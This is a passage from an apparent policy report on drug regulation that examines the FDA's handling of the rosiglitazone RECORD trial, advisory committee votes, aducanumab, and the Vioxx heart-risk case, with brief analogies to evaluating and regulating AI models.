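RECORD's final results, published in 2009, looked more reassuring. Of the 2,220 patients on rosiglitazone, 321 had died of cardiovascular disease or gone to hospital with it, compared with 323 of the 2,227 patients not on the drug. Too few patients had heart attacks to settle the question Nissen and Wolski had raised. The best estimate was a 14% increase in heart attacks, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, a review of the evidence. The EMA accepted the company's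 main result.

The FDA asked one of its medical officers, Thomas Marciniak, to examine the trial's cardiovascular cases. A heart attack entered RECORD's final count only if a trial doctor reported it, someone sent the file to a panel of specialists, and the panel agreed on the diagnosis. The specialists were not supposed to know which drug the patient was taking, but people earlier in the process could. The published total gave only the result of this process, while the case report forms let Marciniak follow it from the beginning.

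The files were long, one of them 1,438 pages, so he read only those of 549 patients, about one in eight. He picked 100 at random and the rest because there had been disputes about how to classify their cases. He told Cohen that he had found 70 serious problems, and that four times as many favoured rosiglitazone as counted against it. For eight patients, all on rosiglitazone, nobody had referred a possible event to the specialists. He calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have made the increase statistically significant.

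These findings raised serious doubt about RECORD but didn't show that its result was wrong. People had already argued over most of the files, so the 13% error rate Marciniak found can't be applied to the whole trial. Ellis Unger, another senior FDA official, called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. GlaxoSmithKline said an FDA inspection had found no systematic problem that would make the data unreliable. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) reported that the two officials also disagreed about the reviewer's job, including how far to dig into a company's data.

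The FDA put the dispute to 33 outside advisers in July 2010. Twelve of them voted to withdraw the drug, according to Citeline's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. Later that year European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, while the FDA kept it on sale under tight restrictions. The European regulators had looked less closely at the data than the FDA but made the harsher decision, although by then they could also read Marciniak's analysis.

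One of the advisers, the statistician Nancy Geller, had said that RECORD would be of little use unless someone judged all the events again. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did this at the FDA's request, and in 2013 it confirmed the original result. Most of the FDA's reviewers accepted Duke's work, but Marciniak did not, according to NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View* (2013). Nissen objected that Duke could judge only the files it got from GlaxoSmithKline, which was facing lawsuits over the drug at the time.

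A second committee met that June. Of its 26 members, 13 voted to loosen the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug. The new analysis had reassured members about the trial but left them unsure about the drug's risk to the heart, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*. The FDA then replaced its limits on who could get rosiglitazone with training for the doctors who prescribed it.

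The FDA was able to raise a precise doubt about RECORD and have someone else investigate it only because it had the patient files as well as the company's summary. For AI, the equivalent of a patient file would be the full transcript of each test, which a reviewer would need to check the score in the developer's report.

But reviewing the files couldn't fix the trial's design. Doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and if one who trusted rosiglitazone had dismissed a patient's chest pain and written nothing down, neither Marciniak nor Duke could have found it. Marciniak wrote in an internal memo that the FDA had not reviewed the protocol before the trial began and would have judged it unacceptable. Concealing the treatment from the doctors would probably have prevented more of the dispute than any later review of the files could settle.

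### Who sits on an advisory committee

The FDA has standing committees for fields such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Their members include physicians, researchers, statisticians, and patient and consumer representatives. The agency can add temporary voting members when a committee lacks the right specialist. Most meetings concern drugs awaiting approval, but committees may also consider drugs already on sale, such as the painkiller Vioxx in February 2001.

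Committee members must declare their financial interests before a meeting, and anyone with a stake in the outcome normally needs an FDA waiver to take part. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, moved to remove drug company employees from the committees, although they can still attend meetings.

The FDA has looked less closely at patient and consumer representatives. Genevieve Kanter and Toni Mankowitz examined nearly 240 voting meetings that 12 committees held between 2013 and 2022 (summarised for their university in Millman, 2026, *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*). At nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one such representative had active ties to an advocacy group that took money from drugmakers. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose product the committee was reviewing. The study doesn't show that these ties changed anyone's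 vote, but the public often had no way to learn about them.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most about a disease, because they have often worked with the companies trying to treat it. In McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, the consultant Kristina Capiak argued that the FDA's tighter limits may have reduced its access to specialists when it was already short of staff. Committees could still draw on some of these experts' knowledge by letting them disclose their ties and speak without voting.

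### From the briefing documents to the vote

FDA reviewers finish an initial assessment of the drug and decide which questions they want outsiders to answer. The sponsor and the FDA staff then normally write separate briefing documents for the advisory committee. GlaxoSmithKline submitted its document, *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007), on 3 July 2007 for a meeting on 30 July. Committee members had up to a month to read it, but the public would see it only one to three days before the meeting.

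Separate documents from the company and the FDA let committee members see where the two disagree, and can also reveal disagreements inside the FDA. The agency's 765-page briefing book for the 2010 rosiglitazone meeting made no firm recommendation because the staff were not unanimous, according to Scrip's *FDA briefing document for Avandia panel meeting reveals split within agency*. The committee heard from both Marciniak and colleagues who doubted his conclusions.

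At an advisory committee meeting, the sponsor and the FDA present their evidence and answer questions. Members of the public can usually speak as well. The committee then discusses the FDA's questions and votes. Members vote at the same time so that they aren't swayed by each other's votes, then explain their choices for the record. These explanations can be more useful than the count, since two members may vote no for reasons that call for different remedies.

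The FDA also writes the question its committee votes on, and the wording can affect the vote. In April 2026 it asked its cancer committee whether AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant had shown a clinically meaningful benefit. In the trial, patients switched to the drug when a blood test found a certain mutation, before scans showed their cancer growing. The committee voted no, six to three. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, told McKenzie that members had become fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was too small to show. She thought a broader discussion of the switching strategy would have been more useful. But the members' worry was reasonable, because a patient who changes drugs early may gain time on one treatment without living any longer.

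Other committee questions are about timing. In 2019 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether to delay approval of the blood cancer drug selinexor until a further trial had reported. The committee voted eight to five for delay, but the FDA approved the drug anyway. A vote to wait is a milder objection than a vote that a drug is unsafe, but a study of agreement between the FDA and its committees has to record both as negative.

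### How often the FDA follows the advice

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of them. In 75% of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers, usually because it turned down a new product they had supported.

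By contrast, when the FDA disagreed with its committees about safety measures for products already on sale, it was usually less cautious than they were. The sample included 27 meetings on whether to add a warning, restrict a product or withdraw it. Zhang told Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, that the FDA departed from the advice after 13 of them and, in 12 of those cases, did not take the recommended action within a year. As with the Davis-Besse reactor, experts' doubts had less effect once the product was in use.

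Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the FDA did, and it had followed 262 of them, or 88%, by November 2022. For new drugs, the result depends heavily on how long one waits:

| What the FDA did about new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
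|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Did not approve after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a later vote replaced. One year after each vote, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers on 22 new drugs and more lenient on eight, which is close to the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 it was stricter on only five and more lenient on 20, because it had since approved more of the drugs its advisers voted for and more of those they voted against.

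Some of those approvals were probably right. The FDA took a median of 700 days to approve a drug after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so companies often had time to produce new evidence. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at that evidence. Daval and colleagues found only eight drugs that went back for a second vote, and all eight received a favourable vote and were then approved.

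Kanter, who wrote a commentary on these results, thinks the FDA may really be asking its committees what is preventing it from approving a drug now. Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, quotes her as saying that a bias toward approval need not be a problem if the public wants quick access to new drugs and accepts the risk, but would be worrying if it came from the industry's influence. The voting figures fit either explanation.

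### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants.

A regulator that ignored its advisers would still often agree with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence is clear enough for the FDA and its committees to reach the same answer independently on 80 of 100 drugs. If the FDA decided the other 20 by tossing a coin, it would match the committees on about ten of them. The overall rate of agreement would be about 90%, slightly higher than the real one.

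A better test would be to record before each meeting what the FDA's reviewers intended to do, and then see how often they changed their minds. Their briefing documents give some idea of what they intended but, as with rosiglitazone, don't always contain a recommendation.

Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah (2020), in *Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)*, found six decisions on cancer drugs in which the FDA overruled the committee. The FDA tended to value a new kind of treatment for patients with few options when it was more lenient than the committee, and it stressed trial design and data integrity when it was stricter. FDA staff are better placed to judge data integrity because they can open the patient files, while a committee has only a short time with the briefing documents.

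Committees can also miss a problem that is visible in those documents. In 2005 a committee recommended approval of the diabetes drug muraglitazar. Independent researchers then analysed the submitted trial data and concluded that the company's analysis was flawed and the drug harmful, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. The committee gave the wrong advice, but disclosing the data gave others a chance to correct it. Studies of how often the FDA follows a committee's vote don't measure this benefit.

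### Aducanumab

The most famous disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Only one of Biogen's two large trials suggested that the drug slowed the disease. When the committee met in November 2020, the FDA and Biogen gave it a joint briefing document. An appendix contained a separate review by Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, who disputed that the evidence was sufficient and presented his view at the meeting.

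The members rejected the evidence almost unanimously, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three members resigned. The approval was the only time between 2017 and 2022 that the agency went against this committee, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

The FDA used accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease on an indirect sign of benefit while the company tests whether patients do better. For aducanumab, the sign was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. But the FDA had told the committee that it was not considering this route. Officials later told House investigators that they had based the change on data from several drug programmes, which had not been available at the meeting.

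Two congressional committees investigated and criticised the approval process. Among other changes, they wanted guidelines for the use of joint briefing documents.

The vote is good evidence that the members were independent, since they resisted a case that the company and FDA officials had presented together, although they could draw on Massie's review, an FDA analysis that supported their doubts. But they had no say on the deciding question, whether removing amyloid was likely enough to help patients. If the new data were persuasive, the FDA could have shown them to the same members and asked again. A rule that the FDA must reconvene a committee when it changes the grounds for a decision would be more useful than a rule that it must obey the vote, because new evidence can be a good reason to overrule an earlier vote.

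### Fewer meetings, and some substitutes

The FDA was already consulting its committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The number of meetings that included a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021.

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the advice after three of them, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs the advisers opposed and rejected one they supported. Jefferies counts fewer meetings than Daval and colleagues do for the same years, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one series. Seven decisions are also too few to show that the FDA has become less willing to follow its advisers' advice.

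The fall in meetings was partly deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and said they took a tremendous amount of work. He later seemed to back away from the idea, and he left the agency in November.

Tidmarsh had a point about the work, and an FDA official complained in March 2026 that too many members don't prepare (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*). But the agency has contributed to the problem. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze kept it from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases under discussion at a cancer meeting in May 2025.

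In the summer of 2025 the FDA also tried "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and another on hormone treatment for the menopause. Medical experts criticised them as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research charity, told BioSpace that the organisers seemed not to want "any real difference of opinion". Such a panel can inform the public, but it is a poor replacement for a meeting where FDA reviewers contradict a company, and sometimes each other, in front of people who may vote either way.

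No committee met to discuss a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. On that day the cancer committee considered camizestrant and backed another AstraZeneca drug by seven votes to one. Outside advisers are not always more cautious than the FDA. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that in July 2026 a committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked.

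That autumn a public meeting on Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy went badly for the company, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. In 2025 the FDA had rejected the therapy after cancelling a meeting on it.

On 30 September 2026, the FDA announced a national search for scientific experts and consumer representatives to fill vacancies on its advisory committees, which it called a cornerstone of its regulatory process (FDA, 2026). Akin (2026) notes in *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* that it is unclear whether filling the seats will lead to more meetings. Another temporary leader may make that decision. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that Brenner was again acting commissioner by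 1 December, and that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

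## Why did Vioxx stay on sale after its heart risk appeared?

In June 2000 the drug company Merck sent the FDA the results of a trial of its painkiller Vioxx. Patients taking Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug, yet Merck kept selling it until 30 September 2004. Merck and the FDA mostly agreed on the number of heart attacks but disagreed about what had caused the difference, whereas the rosiglitazone dispute was about whether the company had counted heart attacks properly.

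Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps platelets, the cells that start blood clots, stick together. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2, so that it would relieve pain without causing ulcers. But COX-2 also helps the body make prostacyclin, which stops platelets from sticking together. Blocking COX-2 alone might therefore make clots more likely. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty testified that Merck's scientists had evidence of this effect on prostacyclin by April 1998 (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004).

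### What the approval trials could show

Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998. The FDA gave the drug a fast six-month review because it promised fewer stomach problems, and approved it in May 1999. The agency's medical reviewer had 58 studies covering 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 took Vioxx. Most took it only briefly, and about 750 took one of the two lower doses for more than a year. That is enough data to show that a drug relieves pain, but heart attacks are too rare for such a small group to reveal a moderate increase.

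The patients were also healthier than those who would later use the drug. Many of the trials excluded people who took aspirin to protect their hearts. In Western Australia in 2000, by contrast, 68.8% of older patients prescribed arthritis drugs were also prescribed drugs for cardiovascular disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. Waxman (2005) notes in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* that Merck had not arranged for experts to judge which of the patients' illnesses in these trials were heart problems. He wrote the memo to fellow members of Congress and based it on more than 20,000 pages of Merck's documents.

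The six-week trials contained a hint of the risk. Of 1,631 patients on Vioxx, 12 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with one of 412 on placebo. The rate was about three times as high on Vioxx, but two more events in the placebo group would have erased the difference. The FDA's reviewer wrote that she could not say with complete certainty whether Vioxx raised the risk, and that answering the question would take a larger database.

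Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, later told the Senate Finance Committee that the original data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". Those data couldn't have ruled out an increased risk either. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given Merck-sponsored lectures, thought the FDA should have insisted on larger trials before approval. Nearly 30 other painkillers were on sale, so patients could have waited for Vioxx.

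### VIGOR

Merck had already started a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of Vioxx a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the highest recommended for long-term use, which made the trial a hard test of the drug's effect on the stomach. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

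VIGOR had no placebo group, because people with rheumatoid arthritis could not go for months without pain relief. It also excluded anyone taking aspirin, which can cause bleeding and would have made the comparison less clear. These choices were sensible for studying harm to the stomach, but Psaty pointed out that excluding aspirin users and people with recent heart disease also made the trial less likely to find convincing evidence of harm to the heart. In emails from 1997 that Singh described to the senators, a Merck scientist had already warned that patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks if a trial excluded aspirin, and that this would "kill the drug".

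VIGOR ended in March 2000. The table gives the rates that Merck and the FDA's reviewers later calculated:

| Events per 100 patients a year | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and other serious stomach events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| All serious clotting events | 1.67 | 0.70 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Heart attacks alone | 0.74 | 0.15 |

If 1,000 patients like those in the VIGOR trial took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, about 24 fewer would have a stomach event and about six more would have a heart attack. Patients usually recover fully from the stomach events, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. The trade-off was probably worse for ordinary patients. In one study, people taking naproxen outside trials had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of the naproxen group in VIGOR.

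### Could naproxen explain the difference?

Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless to the heart and that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Its scientists had predicted in November 1996, before the risk appeared, that Vioxx might look worse in comparisons with older painkillers, because those drugs weakly inhibit clotting, as aspirin does.

Merck presented its evidence to the FDA's advisers in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001). Laboratory studies showed that naproxen kept platelets suppressed from one dose to the next, which most similar painkillers did not. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR also had more bruises and nosebleeds than those on Vioxx. Merck's best evidence came from two continuing trials in which about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease took Vioxx or a placebo. These had shown no more clotting events on Vioxx than on the placebo.

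If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks to bring the rate down from 0.74 in the Vioxx group to 0.15 in the naproxen group. But in 1996 Merck's scientists had assumed that aspirin prevents only 25 to 30%, and later studies of people taking naproxen suggested that it prevents perhaps 15 to 20%. Even if naproxen had worked as well as aspirin, patients on Vioxx would have had more than three times as many heart attacks as people taking neither drug.

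Chance could explain part of this gap, since the naproxen group had only four heart attacks. Counting all clotting events gives an estimate less sensitive to chance. The risk on Vioxx was 2.37 times as high as on naproxen, and the data were compatible with a ratio from 1.39 to 4.06. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would need to prevent only 28% of events to explain the difference, about as many as aspirin prevents. Merck's explanation was therefore possible, but only if naproxen was unusually protective and chance had also exaggerated the result.

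Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer, objected that no placebo-controlled trial had shown that naproxen protects the heart. She also noted that naproxen would be the better drug for the heart whether it was protective or Vioxx was harmful. The FDA's reviewers did not accept Merck's pooled analysis of its earlier trials as reassurance, because those trials differed in length and dose and none was large enough to detect a difference in serious heart events. Two newer, smaller trials seemed to follow the same pattern as VIGOR.

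The FDA took the heart risk to its arthritis advisory committee on 8 February 2001. The members concluded that doctors should be told of "an excess of cardiovascular events in comparison to naproxen". This wording was accurate, but it left open whether Vioxx had caused heart problems or naproxen had prevented them. The pharmacologist Harvey Berman argues in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the committee sidestepped its duty to acknowledge the danger. Its members had no trial that could settle the question, but they could have said how protective naproxen would have to be for Merck's theory to hold.

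### Fourteen months to change a label

The committee's warning did not appear on the Vioxx label until 11 April 2002. Merck had sent the FDA its statistics on 29 June 2000, and the agency's statistician took until December to review them, according to Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. The FDA ran further analyses after the meeting. By October 2001 it had drafted a warning that patients at risk of heart disease should use Vioxx with caution and that heart attacks in the VIGOR trial had been five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen.

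Merck resisted the FDA's proposed label changes for about six months. The law at the time required the FDA and the manufacturer to agree on any changes, so they negotiated in a series of conference calls. FDA officials wanted a graph showing how the gap between the drugs had widened over time, and Merck objected. Merck also wanted to include the Alzheimer's trials, but the FDA thought the label should leave them out until they were finished.

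The final label had no graph and included the Alzheimer's trials. The heart attacks appeared under "precautions" instead of the more prominent "warnings", and the label said the significance of the heart findings was "unknown". The FDA won some points too. It kept out the early trials Merck wanted to add, and the label advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. But Waxman concluded that the agency had given way on several of the main disputes.

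### What Merck told doctors

While the FDA and Merck argued about the label, more than 3,000 Merck representatives visited doctors. A month after announcing the VIGOR results, Merck gave the representatives a "Cardiovascular Card". It suggested that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The card used figures from the trials done before approval and left out VIGOR. An FDA reviewer later told congressional staff that those earlier trials were irrelevant to the drug's safety for the heart.

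The day after the advisory committee met, Merck told its representatives not to raise VIGOR with doctors. If a doctor asked, they were to say they couldn't discuss the study because it was not on the label, although the law allowed them to discuss evidence of a safety problem. Merck could therefore keep using this answer for as long as the label change was delayed. After the label changed in April 2002, representatives could instead read doctors the word "unknown" from it.

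In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx, calling the company's claim of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" "simply incomprehensible". Sales still reached $2.5 billion in 2003. In a 2006 letter titled *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Michael Heinley of Merck called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false". He also described its marketing as balanced and accurate, which seems hard to reconcile with the Cardiovascular Card.

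### APPROVe

Separating the effects of the two drugs required a large, long trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Singh told the senators that Merck announced a heart study of 30,000 patients in November 2001 but never started it. The *New York Times* had reported on a slide prepared for a meeting of Merck executives, and Singh quoted its statement that there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study".

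The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had designed to find out whether Vioxx prevents growths in the colon. Patients in such a trial can safely take a placebo, so half of the 2,586 people enrolled took one and the other half took 25 mg of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose for arthritis. Serious clotting events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Heart attacks and strokes were 2.25 times as common on Vioxx, with a plausible range of 1.24 to 4.08. No patient was taking naproxen, so Merck could no longer attribute the difference to that drug.

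The trial's safety board recommended stopping it. Merck asked the FDA for a meeting on 27 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx three days later. In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), Merck said that the risk had appeared only after 18 months of daily use, and that it had withdrawn the drug because patients had other treatments.

Kweder told the senators that the withdrawal resulted from the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials", which gives the agency too much credit. APPROVe was designed to test a new use for the drug, and it began enrolling patients in February 2000, while VIGOR was still running. The FDA did press Merck to monitor patients' hearts carefully in its trials and to report what it found, which helped make the evidence of heart risk clear when it came.

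### What could Merck and the FDA have known earlier?

In late 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *Lancet* that combined the Vioxx trials in the order their results had become available, to see when the evidence would first have shown a risk. They found that in the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had a little more than twice as many heart attacks as patients on other drugs or placebo, and that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

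Their result depended heavily on VIGOR, because so many of the heart attacks came from that trial, so it didn't fully refute the argument about naproxen. But they found no clear sign that the risk depended on the comparison drug, and their review of other studies suggested that naproxen protects the heart only slightly. At the least, the evidence in 2000 was strong enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk.

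Routine medical records would not have revealed the risk so soon. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reconstructed what British records could have shown as use of the drug grew. The drug's link with heart attacks and similar events became statistically significant only in its third year on the market. The estimated increase in risk was already 48% in the second year, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. A regulator that waited for statistical significance would have acted a year later on almost the same estimate.

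Doctors also had less information than the FDA. The paper on VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. It left out three more heart attacks on Vioxx. The journal's editors published an "expression of concern" in December 2005, after learning that two of the authors had known about the three cases months before publication. The authors replied that these heart attacks happened after the planned cut-off date for heart events. But the trial kept counting stomach events after that date, which favoured Vioxx.

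The FDA knew about all 20 heart attacks before the committee met in 2001, so the omission can't explain the agency's own slowness. The paper also made the finding harder to notice. As Berman points out, it gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of a fivefold risk for Vioxx.

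The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials are more troubling because the FDA may have lacked important information about them. In 2008 Psaty and the statistician Richard Kronmal published a study of internal documents that had emerged in lawsuits against Merck. They reported that in April 2001 the company had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Merck did not give the FDA this analysis at the time. In the report it sent in July, it counted only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards, which made the difference look much smaller.

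Even that report showed more deaths on Vioxx, and the FDA's reviewers asked about them. But the 2002 label, which cited these trials as evidence about the heart, did not mention that the overall death rate was almost twice as high on Vioxx, Singh complained. In Merck's defence, the trials had found no excess of heart attacks, so the deaths did not clearly point to the heart, but they were still a reason to send the FDA every analysis.

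### David Graham's testimony

David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had spent nearly three years studying Vioxx with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. They found that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, a rival drug that also blocks COX-2, and 1.5 times as common on lower doses.

Graham told the senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004) that these results implied nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. The risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe implied 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought that 30 to 40% of those people had probably died. Such figures are very uncertain because they apply the risks from two trials to millions of people who differed in age, health and how long they took the drug. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* also estimates about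 100,000 heart attacks, but only about 10,000 deaths. Even Graham's lowest figure would make Vioxx one of the worst drug disasters in American history.

Graham also accused his superiors of pressing him to change his conclusion that nobody should take high doses of Vioxx. He said the head of the office that approved new drugs suggested the change because the FDA was not planning to issue such a warning. According to Graham, a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Vioxx was withdrawn.

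Kweder gave a different account. She said colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions about the study's design and had pointed out that the label already limited high doses to five days. She said Graham had then revised his conclusions voluntarily. Scientists need to challenge each other's work before an agency publishes it, but an objection based on what the agency plans to do about a drug has no bearing on whether the drug causes heart attacks.

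Graham's wider complaint was that the officials who had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, while his own office could only try to persuade them. He also objected that they demanded 95% certainty of harm before acting. Requiring strong proof that a drug works protects patients from useless drugs, but requiring equally strong proof of harm can keep a dangerous drug on sale.

### Merck's failures and the FDA's

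Merck designed its early trials in ways that were unlikely to reveal harm to the heart, but the FDA could see those designs and approved the drug anyway, so they share responsibility for the missing evidence. Merck's conduct after VIGOR is harder to excuse. It could honestly believe that naproxen explained the results, but it had no good reason to keep its representatives from discussing them or to show doctors a card that left them out. It also had the money and the patients to run a proper heart trial.

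The FDA's reviewers understood the evidence well, but the agency failed to act on their doubts. The reviewers noticed the gap before approval, rejected the pooled trials and saw that the naproxen theory was weak. The agency took more than a year to draft a warning and then accepted a weaker one. In August 2004, when it already had Graham's results, it approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

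### What Congress changed in 2007

Before 2007 the FDA's strongest power over an approved drug was to withdraw the approval, which normally required a formal hearing. It could also warn the public or take a company to court over misleading labels and advertising, but it usually couldn't order a company to change a label or run a new trial. With Vioxx, the agency could negotiate with the company or threaten to remove the drug from sale, which its officials did not think the evidence justified.

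The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the FDA options in between. The FDA can now require a company to study a serious risk after approval, and can demand a clinical trial if reports of side effects and other studies would not be enough. When it learns of a serious new risk, it can order a label change. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days, and the FDA can issue an order within 15 days after they end. The FDA can also impose a risk plan, which may limit who prescribes or receives a drug, as it did with rosiglitazone. A company that disobeys faces fines and can lose the right to sell the drug.

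With these powers, the FDA could probably have ended the six-month argument over the Vioxx label in about three months. It could also have ordered the heart trial that Merck never ran, although the results would have taken years. But the deadlines begin only when the agency tells the company what it wants, and the FDA had the VIGOR data for more than 15 months before it drafted its warning. An AI regulator that could block a model's release but not order new tests or restrictions afterwards would be limited in the same way the FDA was before it gained these powers.

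Congress did not create the independent drug safety office that Singh and Psaty had recommended, so the officials who approve a drug still have a large say in whether the FDA uses its new powers. In September 2004, the officials responsible for Vioxx saw no problem that would have required such powers.

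## Should regulators publish what was wrong with a submission?

In February 2001 the FDA published its reviewers' doubts about Merck's explanation of the heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, as part of the material for an advisory committee. But if the agency had refused to approve the drug in 1999, it would have sent Merck its reasons in a letter and kept the letter secret. The NRC publishes most of its objections to a reactor while it is still reviewing the application. The FAA publishes hardly any of its objections to an aircraft.

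### What each agency discloses

The NRC puts a reactor company's application, the NRC's written questions, the company's answers and the final safety evaluation report in an online library, so outsiders could read about the eight gaps in Oklo's reports and the material NuScale had deleted. A company that wants to keep part of a document secret has to mark it, explain under oath why releasing it would do harm, and normally supply a second version for the public. The NRC then decides whether to agree. It also withholds security plans and details that could help someone attack a plant. The main gap in the public record comes from audits. If reviewers read a calculation at a company's offices and never ask for a copy, the public can't see it.

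The FAA treats most certification data as the manufacturer's property. Its staff may not release an applicant's design data, or the evidence behind them, without the applicant's written permission, according to *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023), an appeals court ruling on the 737 MAX. The agency publishes the certificate and the special conditions a design must meet, but it normally keeps the hazard analysis and its engineers' comments on it private.

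How much the FDA discloses has depended on whether it approved the drug. After an approval, it usually posts its reviewers' reports, often with any earlier complete response letter. Such a letter tells a sponsor why the FDA can't approve its application in its present form. Eglovitch (2025) explains in *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected* that, until approval, the agency's regulations bar it from revealing even that an application exists, unless that is already public. So the public could learn more about the early failures of a drug that was later approved than about a drug that never reached the market.

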